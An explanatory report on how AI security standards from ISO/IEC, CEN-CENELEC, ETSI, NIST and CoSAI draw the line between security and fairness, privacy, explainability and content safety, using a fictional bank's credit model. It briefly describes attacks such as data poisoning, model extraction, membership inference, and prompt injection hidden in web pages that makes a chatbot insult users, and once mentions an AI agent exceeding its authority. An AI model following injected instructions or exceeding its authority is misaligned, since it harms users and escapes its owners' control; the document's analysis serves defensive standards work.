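# The scope of AI security and its boundary with fairness, explainability, privacy and content safety

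## Trustworthy AI, security and the bodies that write the standards

AI security is the protection of AI systems, including their models and data, against attack. It is part of trustworthy AI, an umbrella term for the properties people want in an AI system, including security, safety, fairness, explainability, privacy and reliability. Standards bodies tend to have one group write their security documents and another write those on fairness or explainability, so an organisation can fully comply with a security standard without addressing bias.

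A bank might use a machine-learning model to decide loan applications. A competitor could send the model thousands of made-up applications and use the answers to train a copy. The model might also turn down sound borrowers from one district more often than equally sound borrowers from elsewhere. Either fault would give a customer or a regulator reason to distrust the system, but two different international committees deal with them. According to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025), a catalogue entry from Germany's national standards institute, the draft guidance on security threats to AI belongs to the working group on security controls and services in subcommittee 27 of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the two main international standards organisations. According to DIN's *ISO/IEC TS 12791* (2024), the specification on unwanted bias belongs to subcommittee 42, in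 a working group called "Trustworthiness". The name is a little confusing, since the usual lists of what makes AI trustworthy include security.

### The seven characteristics

One such list comes from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework (now under revision), the characteristics of a trustworthy system number seven:

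- Valid and reliable: the system does the job its owners intend, and goes on doing it under the conditions they expect. Accuracy and robustness belong here.
- Safe: under defined conditions, the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: the system keeps out unauthorised access and use, and it can withstand or recover from unexpected events, attacks included.
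- Accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached a decision, and what the output means in the setting where they use it.
- Privacy-enhanced: the design respects people's anonymity and their control over information about themselves.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the people responsible for the system deal with harmful bias and discrimination. Balanced predictions across groups are not enough for this, since the same system may still shut out people with disabilities.

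Security is one of the seven entries, and NIST gives "highly secure but unfair systems" as an example of an undesirable result. The entries also interfere with one another. When data are sparse, for instance, a privacy-protecting technique can lower a model's accuracy, which can then affect how fairly the model treats people. Content safety, keeping a model from producing harmful output such as hateful text, misinformation or instructions for crime, has no entry of its own. NIST's definition of "safe" might cover bomb-making instructions, but it fits hateful text poorly.

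### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

NIST defines a secure system as one that can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that information security traditionally protects. All three also apply to AI if their definitions are broadened somewhat.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. An outsider breaches the confidentiality of patient records if they query a hospital's model and recover patients' details from the records used to train it.

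Integrity means that information and systems stay as their owners intend, free of unauthorised interference. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks, mentions doctored images that made a vision system mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Such an attacker changes only what the camera sees, not the model's code or stored parameters. So integrity here has to cover the system's behaviour as well as its files. The taxonomy accordingly defines an integrity violation as an attack that forces the system to misperform against its objectives and produce outputs that serve the attacker's objectives.

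Availability means that users get timely and reliable access. An energy-latency attack can undermine it with inputs that require far more computation than normal ones, which slows the model and increases its energy use.

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning often write "privacy" where other security specialists would write "confidentiality", and Vassilev and colleagues do the same. In their taxonomy, stealing a company's model counts as a privacy compromise even if the model contains no information about any person. This usage can mislead, because privacy in the wider sense is people's interest in how others collect, use and disclose data about them, including those with permission to hold it.

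### The main attacks

An attacker can target a model during training or once it is in use. In data poisoning, which happens during training, the attacker inserts or alters examples so that the model misbehaves, either in general or only when a particular trigger appears, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. One of the few documented cases outside the laboratory is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and users corrupted it in less than a day.

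In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model err, without interfering with its training. The changes to the input are often too slight for a person to notice. The doctored stop sign is an example.

Attackers use three other attacks to get information out of a model. In model extraction, the attacker submits queries and uses the answers to work out the model's architecture or parameters, or to build a substitute that performs about as well, as the bank's competitor did. Extraction is often a first step, because an attacker who knows a model's parameters can design much better attacks on it. Model inversion reconstructs a typical example of a category in the training data, such as an image that resembles the training images in that category, but it cannot return the original records.

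A membership inference attack tries only to find out whether a given record was in the training data. If the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The simplest method works because training lowers a model's error on the examples it learns from. The attacker measures the model's error on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. Vassilev and colleagues count this method among the most efficient and widely used.

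The last two attacks concern generative models, above all the large language models behind chatbots. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it works on in the same stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in the model's input that make it act against its intended use. The attacker may type them in directly or hide them in a web page or document that the model will read for another user, who is often the victim. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues add misuse as a separate attacker's goal for generative models, one with no counterpart among the three traditional properties.

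Their taxonomy leaves out failures that occur without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. It also leaves out attacks on the ordinary hardware, software and networks that an AI system runs on, which fall under conventional cybersecurity. If the bank's competitor had broken into a server and copied the model file, the bank would have lost the same model, but through a kind of attack that security teams knew long before machine learning.

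### Who writes the standards

Six groups matter most for the boundary between security and the rest.

| Body | Its part in AI standards | Standing of its documents |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1, subcommittee 27 (SC 27) | Information security, cybersecurity and privacy, including the security of AI | International and voluntary |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1, subcommittee 42 (SC 42) | AI in general, including bias and explainability | International and voluntary |
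| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | AI standards for Europe | European; can acquire legal effect in the EU |
| ETSI's committee on Securing AI | Security of AI | European; can acquire legal effect in the EU |
| NIST | Frameworks, taxonomies and guidance | Voluntary, from a US government agency |
| OASIS, host of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | Shared industry work on AI security | Voluntary, from an industry consortium |

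Countries take part in both the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and each country has one vote, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. SC 27 is the older and larger of the two subcommittees, with 55 participating national members and over 2,000 registered experts (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). SC 42 first met in 2018 and has 49 participating members and more than 800 experts, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

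Under trustworthiness, the plan lists ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's documents on bias and explainability. Where its subject overlaps with another committee's, SC 42 often sets up a joint working group. It currently has joint groups for software engineering, health informatics, functional safety, natural language processing, conformity assessment and financial systems. It has none for security, but for "security, cybersecurity and privacy protection for AI" it reports an "enhanced liaison" with SC 27, plus ad hoc groups for particular collaborations. Liaison gives each committee access to the other's documents, but it is a looser arrangement than drafting documents together.

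The division between the two committees does not match NIST's list neatly, however. ISO groups privacy with security in SC 27's remit, and SC 42 has begun work on assessing resilience, which NIST pairs with security.

The committees also differ in their outside liaisons. SC 27's include the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the software security foundation OWASP and the European Data Protection Board. ISO's list for SC 42 includes Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and UNESCO. ETSI has a liaison with both committees, and OASIS only with SC 27. These lists are weak evidence of who drafts the text, but they suggest which complaints each committee is likely to hear.

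CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and they have a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has a technical committee for the security of AI. EU law recognises all three organisations as European standards bodies, a status that neither NIST nor OASIS has. NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, and it has influence because others choose to adopt its terms. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy creates no legal requirement. CoSAI's documents bind only those who have agreed to follow them.

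### Scope clauses and kinds of standard

Almost every standard or committee charter has a scope clause, which sets out what the document or group covers and sometimes what it does not. The three-sentence clause in the bias specification (ISO, 2024) states that the document addresses unwanted bias in AI systems that use machine learning for classification and regression, provides mitigation techniques for the whole life cycle of a system, and applies to organisations of every type and size. Classification means sorting cases into categories and regression means predicting a number, so the specification covers the bank's yes-or-no loan decisions. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that writes demeaning things about the same district, because free text is neither of these on an ordinary reading. The clause doesn't explicitly exclude chatbots, and readers have to infer much of any scope boundary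 from omissions like this.

A scope clause defines what a document covers but not whether it is binding. ISO/IEC 27090, SC 27's document on threats to AI, is guidance, so organisations can choose how much of its advice to follow. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultant's page and therefore a secondary source, dates the document's publication to October 2026. It describes about a page of advice for each of at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection.

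A voluntary standard may also contain requirements, which an auditor can check one by one. The best-known example from SC 27 is ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, and many organisations pay for certification against it. A supplier has little choice about following a voluntary standard once a customer writes it into a contract or a legislator refers to it in a law.

A harmonised standard is one that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume that their products meet the legal requirements it covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. A company may instead prove compliance in another way, but this usually takes more work.

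European publication alone does not have this effect. JTC 21 issued the international bias specification as a European document in late 2024, with the same scope text, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024* (2024). It remains a technical specification, and a bank that applied every technique in it would gain no presumption of conformity with any EU law.

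## What makes a problem a security problem

The definitions in security standards contain four tests for deciding whether a fault in an AI system is a security problem. The tests concern what the system has lost, who caused the loss, whether that person had permission, and whether the weakness comes from AI or from ordinary software. They come from different definitions and don't always give the same result.

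### One unfair model with four possible histories

Suppose that the bank's credit model approves 60% of applicants from group A but only 40% of equally creditworthy applicants from group B. (The numbers and the histories below are fictional.) If 1,000 people from each group apply, 600 from group A get a loan and 400 from group B. At group A's rate, another 200 people in group B would have got one. The bank could have ended up with this model in several ways:

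- **Skewed historical data.** The bank trained the model to imitate its loan officers' past decisions. Over the years the officers had refused 2,000 sound borrowers from group B, and the model learned the pattern from those refusals.
- **Poisoning by an outsider.** The officers had been fair and had approved all 2,000. Someone outside the bank then used a stolen password to open the training file and changed the 2,000 approvals to refusals.
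- **Sabotage by an employee.** The officers had again been fair. An engineer whose job includes correcting the training file changed the same 2,000 entries out of spite, with her own password.
- **Drift.** Drift is a change in the world that makes what a model has learned out of date. The training file was sound, and at first the model approved 60% of both groups. Then many people in group B moved from salaried jobs to freelance work that paid just as well. The model still treated freelance work as a sign of risk, and over two years group B's approval rate slid to 40%.

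The training file is the same in the cases of the loan officers, the outsider and the engineer, so the bank would get much the same model from each. Nobody could tell these cases apart by examining the model alone.

### Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability

The traditional test is whether the system has lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. The usual definitions of these properties come from ISO/IEC 27000. *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, prEN 18282, 2026), a draft European standard, copies them. Both documents define integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness".

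The definition of confidentiality refers to "unauthorized individuals, entities, or processes", and that of availability to "an authorized entity". The definition of integrity doesn't mention authorisation, so it can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, information keeps its integrity as long as nobody changes it, deliberately or by accident, in a way its owner didn't intend. On the loose reading, information has integrity only if it is correct.

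The training file containing the loan officers' refusals passes on the strict reading because it records exactly what the officers decided, and a comparison with an archived copy would find no changes. It fails on the loose reading because it contains 2,000 mistakes about who was creditworthy.

On the loose reading, integrity means correct outputs, so any wrong output would be a security failure. Machine-learning systems can't reach 100% in both precision and recall, as Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) point out in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA. For the bank, precision is the share of approved applicants who repay, and recall is the share of good borrowers whom the model approves. A developer often has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Every machine-learning model would therefore have security failures in normal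 use, including a chatbot that invents a court case and a model whose bias makes its predictions less accurate for one group.

SC 27's wording doesn't quite rule this out. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft of *Information security management systems — Overview*, a revision of ISO/IEC 27000, defines information security as the "preservation" of the three properties. This supports the strict reading, because nobody can preserve accuracy the file never had. But the same draft also states that an organisation can suffer if its information "lacks or loses integrity". This wording allows the loose reading, because information can lack integrity from the start. The difficulty doesn't arise in the NIST taxonomy of attacks, where an integrity violation requires an attacker by definition.

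Even the strict reading covers many events without an attacker. The 2025 draft lists human error, fire, flood and climate change among the sources of threats, along with theft and sabotage. CEN-CENELEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an event or series of events that compromises, or could compromise, one of the three properties. If a clerk deleted half the training file by mistake, the file would no longer be complete, and the bank would have a cybersecurity incident under that definition.

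### A malicious third party

The same draft also contains a much narrower test. JTC 21 defines "cybersecurity for AI systems" as the activities needed to keep a system resilient against attempts to alter its use, behaviour or performance, or to compromise its security properties. The attempts have to come from "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities". CEN-CENELEC credits this wording to Recital 76 of the EU's 2024 AI Act. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose, and they don't create obligations by themselves.

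Drift meets almost none of the definition's parts, since nobody attempted anything. Some of the loan officers may have acted out of malice towards group B, but they weren't trying to alter a model's behaviour, and the bank may not have had a model when they made their decisions.

The introduction to prEN 18282 refers to "unauthorized third parties", while the definition refers to "malicious" ones. Most attackers are both, but a researcher who breaks into a bank's system to expose a flaw and then reports it is unauthorised without being malicious. The draft is still out for comment, so the final text may use one word throughout.

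Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose a simpler rule based on intention. They define AI safety as a system's ability to "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes", and AI security as its ability to withstand "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" while keeping the three traditional properties. On their account, a security problem involves a valuable asset, an adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

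They illustrate the distinction with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line may garble, so she adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob recalculates and compares. This works against noise but not against Eve, an eavesdropper who alters the message and calculates a new checksum to match. To guard against Eve, Alice has to calculate the number with a secret key that only she and Bob share. Eve can't forge the result, called a message authentication code, without the key. The accident and the attack may change the same letters in the message, but they call for different tools.

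The bank could protect its training file with a code of this kind, which would reveal the outsider's changes unless the outsider also stole the key. The code wouldn't help with the loan officers' refusals, which were wrong before the bank calculated the code, and it might not help against the engineer, who could well need the key for her job.

Lin and colleagues treat unintended bias as a safety problem, along with errors that appear when real-world conditions differ from the training data. Their examples include a medical AI system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of embedded bias. Skewed historical data and drift would therefore be safety problems. The outsider and the engineer would both be security problems, since the paper lists "malicious insiders" among the adversaries.

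This division is clear, but it comes from three academics rather than a standard, and other writers use the words differently. Lin and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which puts malicious use under safety. Their own "safety" includes bias, toxic output, reliability and even transparency, which makes it far wider than "safe" in NIST's list of seven characteristics. Intention can therefore separate security problems from other problems, but it doesn't help to sort those other problems into categories.

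### Unauthorised access or use

ISO/IEC's *Information security management systems — Overview and vocabulary* (2018), the previous edition of ISO/IEC 27000, defines an attack as an attempt to "destroy, expose, alter, disable, steal or gain unauthorized access to" an asset, or to make "unauthorized use" of one. This definition refers to permission rather than malice. The wording goes back at least to the first edition (2009), which defines an asset as "anything that has value to the organization". JTC 21 uses the same definition of attack in prEN 18282.

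Read literally, "unauthorized" applies only to access and use in this sentence, so any attempt to alter an asset is an attack, whoever makes it. Retraining alters a model, so it would count as an attack even when the bank retrains its own. The sentence makes sense only if "unauthorized" applies to the whole list.

With that fix, the definition differs from the one based on malicious third parties in two useful ways. It doesn't require malice, so the well-meaning researcher who breaks in has carried out an attack. It also doesn't require an outsider, because someone with authorised access can use it in an unauthorised way. The engineer had permission to open the training file and correct mistakes in it, but not to introduce them.

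It is harder to judge whether a customer's use of a system is unauthorised than an employee's. A broker with a login to the bank's system might submit fifty versions of a client's application, changing the description of the client's job each time until the model approves one. Every description is defensible, and the broker has permission to submit applications and hasn't altered the model or its data. Her use is unauthorised if the bank's terms limit her to one application per client, but probably not if the terms set no limit. A similar doubt applies to the competitor who copied the bank's model by submitting made-up applications, and to jailbreaks, because a chatbot's user is entitled to type a prompt.

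So the bank can partly decide what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms of use. The test is easy to apply when the terms are detailed, but two banks could classify the same conduct differently, and a careless bank with vague terms would count fewer attacks.

The source of the definition has recently changed purpose, though the definition is probably still influential. ISO/IEC 27000 served for years as the glossary for the whole series, but ISO/IEC's foreword to the new edition (2026), published in July, describes it as "no longer a terminology document". The 2025 draft didn't define "attack". According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27000* (2026), the new edition keeps only a dozen definitions, while the official definitions remain available in ISO's and IEC's online databases. prEN 18282, which went out for comment in May, credits its definition to an edition that ISO and IEC replaced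 in July.

### A weakness specific to AI

The last test separates AI security from conventional cybersecurity. JTC 21's prEN 18282 covers only vulnerabilities, threats and risks "that are specific to AI systems". It defines conventional cybersecurity as "non-AI-specific cybersecurity", which is useful only to readers who already know what is specific to AI.

A practical test would be to imagine the same system with hand-written rules in place of a trained model and check whether the weakness remains. A thief could copy files from a server either way. But changing old loan decisions in a bank's training file does harm because a model learns from them. If the bank's staff had written the approval rules by hand, the same changes would only have damaged its records.

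One incident can easily involve both sorts of weakness. The outsider used a stolen password, which is a conventional problem, and then poisoned a model, which is specific to AI. The bank needs better passwords and better checks on its training data. Bezombes and colleagues argue that AI is essentially software, so organisations can apply existing software security measures to it with some extra guidance. If they are right, conventional measures would provide much of the protection even when the attack is new. They add that this approach has limits, partly because some aspects of the subject are still being researched and may not be ready for standards.

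### Comparing the answers

The table applies each test to each history. "Loose reading" means that integrity requires the information to be correct.

| History | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability? | Malicious third party? | Unauthorised access or use? | Weakness specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed historical data | Only on the loose reading | No | No | Yes |
| Poisoning by an outsider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the stolen password |
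| Sabotage by an employee | Yes | Malicious, but probably not a third party | Authorised access, unauthorised use | Yes |
| Drift | Only on the loose reading | No | No | Yes |

The answers in the last column are almost identical. Learning a bad pattern from old decisions is just as specific to AI as learning it from poisoned ones, so this test can't be used to tell a security problem from a fairness problem. It is useful only for settling which kind of security a problem involves, once somebody has decided it is a security problem.

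The loose reading of integrity also gives the same answer for all four histories. It makes each one a security failure, so the bank's security team would be responsible for decisions that loan officers made before the model existed. The strict reading is much better and happens to give the right result here, but it would also count the clerk's accidental deletion as a security failure, even though it involves no attack.

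The engineer is the hardest case, because a third party is ordinarily someone outside the relationship in question, and she works for the bank. A passage from the new ISO/IEC 27000, quoted by ISO27001security, also suggests that employees aren't third parties. It lists employees, customers, suppliers and shareholders among an organisation's interested parties. It then adds competitors and criminals, and says that security controls should protect the organisation from "such third parties", which most naturally refers to the competitors and criminals. This evidence is indirect, because the document covers information security management in general and SC 27 didn't write it to explain an EU recital.

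prEN 18282 itself contains evidence on the other side. CEN-CENELEC defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker manipulates the data used to train a model, and does not require the attacker to be an outsider. Read literally, the definitions make the engineer's act a data poisoning attack, yet protecting the bank against her may not be part of "cybersecurity for AI systems". It is hard to believe that JTC 21 intended this. The draft's scope clause lists data poisoning among the attacks that organisations should prevent and detect, and a company that guarded its training data against everyone except its own staff would leave out the people with the easiest access. Deleting the word "third" would remove the problem.

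### ENISA's narrow and broad readings

Some writers would still include skewed data and drift in cybersecurity, for a reason other than the loose reading of integrity. In a March 2023 report, written when the AI Act was still a draft, Bezombes and colleagues distinguish a narrow and a broad interpretation of AI cybersecurity. The narrow one is protection against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system's components, data and processes. The broad one adds features of trustworthy AI, such as data quality, human oversight, robustness, accuracy, explainability, transparency and traceability.

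On the narrow interpretation, the outsider and the engineer are cybersecurity problems and the other two histories aren't. On the broad interpretation, the loan officers' refusals could count as a failure of data quality, and drift as a failure of accuracy or oversight. Fairness isn't on ENISA's list, but that may not mean much, because the list only gives examples and ENISA's report elsewhere treats biased data as something a data quality procedure should catch.

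The case for the broad interpretation is that the same measures often serve both purposes. Staff who monitor a model to see whether it works properly may also notice an attack. Bezombes and colleagues describe procedures that should check training data for bias, deliberate poisoning and wrong labels, whether the labels are wrong on purpose or by mistake. Such an audit might find the 2,000 wrong refusals in the bank's training file, no matter who was responsible. The bank would then know that the data were bad but not why, so it would be odd to limit the audit to deliberate tampering.

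This is a good argument for security and data quality staff to work together, but a weaker one for calling all of it cybersecurity. If cybersecurity includes explainability and accuracy, an organisation still needs another name for protection against attackers, who adapt to defences in a way that drift and old loan decisions do not. The ENISA report itself starts from the narrow interpretation and supplements it with the broad one.

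Bezombes and colleagues also assigned the narrow interpretation to JTC 13, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC for cybersecurity and data protection, and the broad one to JTC 21. Three years later, this division looks less clear. A working group of JTC 21 drafted prEN 18282, which uses a narrow definition of cybersecurity that covers only attempts by malicious third parties.

### What the adversary test leaves undecided

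The most useful test is whether a malicious person, who may be an insider, acted against the system. The loan officers and the outsider produced the same training file, but only the outsider's case should go to a security team, because the outsider set out to corrupt the model. The authorisation test gives the same answers for all four histories and handles the engineer's case more neatly. But it depends on the owner's rules, which may not cover a case like the broker's.

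Malice alone doesn't make a problem a security problem. Suppose the bank's owner, rather than the engineer, had ordered the change to the 2,000 entries to keep out group B. The owner is as malicious as the engineer was, and the applicants suffer the same refusals. But nobody has attacked the bank, because the owner isn't a third party and has authority over the file, and the model does exactly what its owner wants. In security, an adversary is someone who acts against the wishes of whoever controls the system. The definition of an asset as something of value "to the organization" also favors the owner. These definitions give no particular standing to the applicants, even though they are the ones harmed. The case doesn't fit the definition of safety that Lin and colleagues propose either, because the harm is intentional.

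The test also depends on facts that the bank may not have. At first, the bank sees only a gap of 20 percentage points between two groups. If the outsider stole the engineer's password, the access records would show her account whether she or the outsider was using it, and finding out which could take a long investigation. If the records are missing, the bank may never be able to distinguish tampering from the loan officers' old habits. It has to choose a team to investigate before it knows whether the gap is a security problem. Malice is even harder to judge when no person is obviously responsible, as when an AI agent exceeds its authority.

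Adversaries may also exploit predictable biases in a system, as Lin and colleagues note. If fraudsters discovered that the bank's model was lenient towards group A, they could invent applicants who appeared to belong to it. The fraud would be a security problem, even though the bias it relied on was a fairness problem that no adversary had caused. Blocking the fraudsters' accounts would stop the fraud for a while but leave the unequal approval rates unchanged.

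Even in a clear case of poisoning, the security team can't fix everything. The team could lock the outsider out, restore the 2,000 entries and retrain the model, and the bank would again approve 60% of both groups. But the bank would already have turned down 200 more people in group B than it should have. Someone would need to find those applicants and reconsider their loans, and none of the four tests determines who should do this.

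## How published scope clauses draw the line

A standard's scope clause usually draws the line already, so readers rarely have to apply tests like these themselves. Four recent documents on AI security each draw it differently. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) listed the topics it didn't expect to work on. ETSI described AI security as part of cybersecurity and excluded no topic by name. SC 27 replaced a noun in its draft with a narrower one. NIST keeps every aspect of trustworthy AI in one framework and is writing a separate document for cybersecurity.

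### An exclusion list: CoSAI's charter

CoSAI began in 2024, and CoSAI's *OP Charter*, its founding document, deals with scope in three short paragraphs. ("OP" stands for "open project", the form in which OASIS hosts the coalition.) The general aim is to help people build, integrate, deploy and operate AI systems securely, and so to reduce "security risks specific to AI systems". Two lists of examples follow:

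- In scope: model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection, "scaled abuse prevention", membership inference, model inversion, gradient inversion, and the extraction of confidential information from training data. (Gradient inversion reconstructs private data from the numerical updates that a model's trainer calculates from them.)
- Out of scope: misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, the generation of malware or phishing messages, and "other topics in the domain of content safety". (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.)

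Because the charter lists its exclusions, members can find out from one line whether the coalition will write guidance on hallucinations, whereas readers of the international bias specification have to work out for themselves whether it covers chatbots.

But CoSAI sorted the two lists differently. Most of the inclusions are things an attacker does to a system, while the exclusions are mostly things a system produces, so one incident can appear on both. Suppose the bank also runs a customer chatbot, and someone hides instructions in a web page that make the chatbot insult anyone who asks about a mortgage. The hidden instructions are in scope as prompt injection, but the insults are excluded as abusive content. Similarly, when the outsider poisoned the credit model, the data poisoning was in scope but the resulting bias was not.

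CoSAI calls the exclusions "topics", which suggests that the charter's lists divide up work rather than incidents. The bank would probably want to stop its chatbot from following instructions in web pages and to filter out insults, but the coalition would help only with the first.

Bias fits awkwardly among CoSAI's exclusions because the closing words of the list imply that everything before them belongs to content safety. That label fits a chatbot that writes demeaning things about a district, but not a credit model that refuses loans to people from the district, since the model outputs only a yes or a no. Unfair lending would probably still fall outside CoSAI's scope even if the exclusion covered only bias in written or visual content, because the general aim covers only security risks, and unfair lending isn't one unless somebody has tampered with the model.

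"Scaled abuse prevention" is also odd, because it is a defence in a list of risks, and CoSAI doesn't explain it. It may mean stopping people from opening thousands of accounts to exploit a model, which is close to ordinary security work. It could also mean stopping them from producing phishing emails in bulk, which the exclusions seem to rule out.

The exclusion of malware has a similar weakness. One of CoSAI's original workstreams aims to help defenders counter the offensive cyber capabilities of AI models. The coalition therefore works on protecting companies against malware that a model has written, but not on getting the model to refuse to write it. However, CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* lists recommendations for preventing abuse of public language models among this workstream's planned outputs. Those recommendations could cover only account checks and usage limits, but most readers would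 expect some discussion of what a model should refuse to do.

Neither list mentions explainability, human oversight or drift. Readers have to decide from the general aim whether these topics count as security risks, although a scope clause is supposed to settle that.

### The charter since 2024

CoSAI's current web page neither repeats the exclusions nor withdraws them. It lists four workstreams, up from three in an earlier version. The new one covers secure design for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own by operating other software. CoSAI has also renamed its governance workstream twice, and the name no longer includes the word "privacy". CoSAI (2026) announces no change of scope in its review of the coalition's second year. This is weak evidence that the exclusions still apply, because most organisations wouldn't announce an amendment in a review of achievements.

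The coalition's work has since expanded, and one of its special interest groups now deals with the security of code that people write with AI assistance. If a coding assistant leaves a security hole in a program by mistake, nobody has attacked the assistant, and its mistake looks more like a hallucination than like anything the scope clause includes. The group is clearly doing security work, since someone may later attack the program, but the program is what is at risk, and it may contain no AI.

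The charter's wording leaves room for this sort of growth. CoSAI "does not envision" the excluded topics as in scope, which sounds more like a plan than a prohibition. Its governing board decides which workstreams exist, and each sponsoring organisation has one vote on the board, as does the technical steering committee. If enough sponsors wanted guidance on hallucinations, the scope clause probably wouldn't stop them.

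### A positive definition: ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard whose 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions cover a system from design to disposal. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard.

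The scope clause of ETSI's standard covers baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, including generative AI. In it, ETSI describes AI security as "a subset of cybersecurity". The clause excludes no topics, and its only exclusion is for academics who build AI systems purely for research and won't deploy them.

A definition that states what is in scope doesn't need updating whenever someone thinks of a new harm. However, this one depends on what "cybersecurity" means, and ETSI's list of definitions includes neither that term nor "AI security". Readers can reasonably conclude that the standard doesn't cover fairness for its own sake, because the usual definitions of cybersecurity don't include it, but they can't tell from the scope clause whether the standard covers accidents.

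Most of the provisions are clearly about security. For example, developers who give outsiders access to a model must apply controls against attacks, such as limits on how fast anyone can query it. Such a limit would have slowed the competitor who copied the bank's model. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let recipients check that nobody has swapped or altered part of a model.

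Several other provisions involve properties that usually belong to other workstreams, but not all of them are binding. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an organisation can ignore a "should" provision and still conform to the standard.

| Provision | What ETSI asks for | Force | Property involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Systems that withstand unexpected inputs and system failure, as well as attacks | Shall | Reliability |
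| 5.1.2-5 | Uses that suit the sensitivity of the training data | Shall | Privacy |
| 5.1.4-1 | Ways for people to oversee the system | Should | Human oversight |
| 5.1.4-2 | Outputs that people can easily assess, for example because they are explainable | Should | Explainability |
| 5.1.4-3 | Technical measures to support human oversight, if the organisation relies on it to control risk | Shall | Human oversight |
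| 5.3.1-1 | Information for users on where and how others will use, access and store their data | Shall | Privacy |
| 5.3.1-2.1 | Guidance on appropriate use, limitations and possible failures | Shall | Transparency |
| 5.4.2-2 | Analysis of logs to check for undesired outputs, including those due to drift | Should | Reliability |

ETSI's requirement on system failure brings accidents within AI security, since a system can fail or receive an unexpected input without any attacker. ETSI's scope is therefore wider than the definition in JTC 21's prEN 18282, which covers only attempts by malicious third parties.

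### Oversight, explanations and drift in ETSI's provisions

ETSI recommends explainable outputs for a limited purpose, which is to help people assess outputs "that they are responsible for". At the bank, this might be a loan officer who signs off on the model's decisions. If poisoning or drift made the model suddenly refuse every freelancer, an explanation of its decisions could show the officer what had changed. A refused freelancer isn't responsible for the output, so the provision doesn't entitle her to an explanation.

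The provisions on oversight are similar. ETSI only recommends that designers make oversight possible, but an organisation that relies on oversight as a safeguard has to provide technical measures that make it work. Suppose the bank told an auditor that an officer reviewed every refusal, but the officer's screen showed only the word "refused". The officer would have too little information to review the refusals properly, so a security auditor would have good reason to object, whatever they thought of human oversight as an ethical principle.

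The recommendation on logs names both drift and data poisoning as possible causes of unexpected behaviour. This is practical, since the bank may not know the cause at first. Its security team would therefore have reason to check logs that show drift, even if the drift proved harmless to security. A related provision (5.4.2-4) is narrower and recommends monitoring performance for changes "that could affect security".

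None of the 72 provisions deals with fairness or bias, including the one on logs. Under that provision, operators should check that models continue to produce "desired outputs", but the operator decides what those are. A bank content to approve 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B would find nothing wrong in its logs.

Content safety gets only slightly more attention. ETSI defines guardrails as rules that limit a system's outputs and behaviour, and the definition mentions safety and ethical guidelines. But the only provision that mentions guardrails recommends that developers document them. ETSI also recommends telling users about prohibited uses. A developer could follow both recommendations and still sell a chatbot that writes hateful text on request, as long as the documentation was accurate.

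### Telling users about their data

The requirement to tell users about their data goes furthest beyond security. It is compulsory even if no attacker exists. If a customer types her salary into the bank's chatbot, the bank has to tell her where it will store this information, and whether it will let employees read it or use it for retraining. The bank itself has authorised these uses. The notice may help security a little, because a customer who knows that other people will read her messages may leave out details that a thief could later steal, but ETSI doesn't give this or any other reason for the requirement.

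The requirement also protects fewer people than it might seem to. ETSI defines end-users as employees and consumers who use an AI system. If a loan officer enters an applicant's details into the credit model, the officer is the user. The applicant provides nearly all the data, but the bank doesn't owe her a notice under this provision. (She may well have rights under data protection law, which ETSI reminds everyone in the supply chain to consider.)

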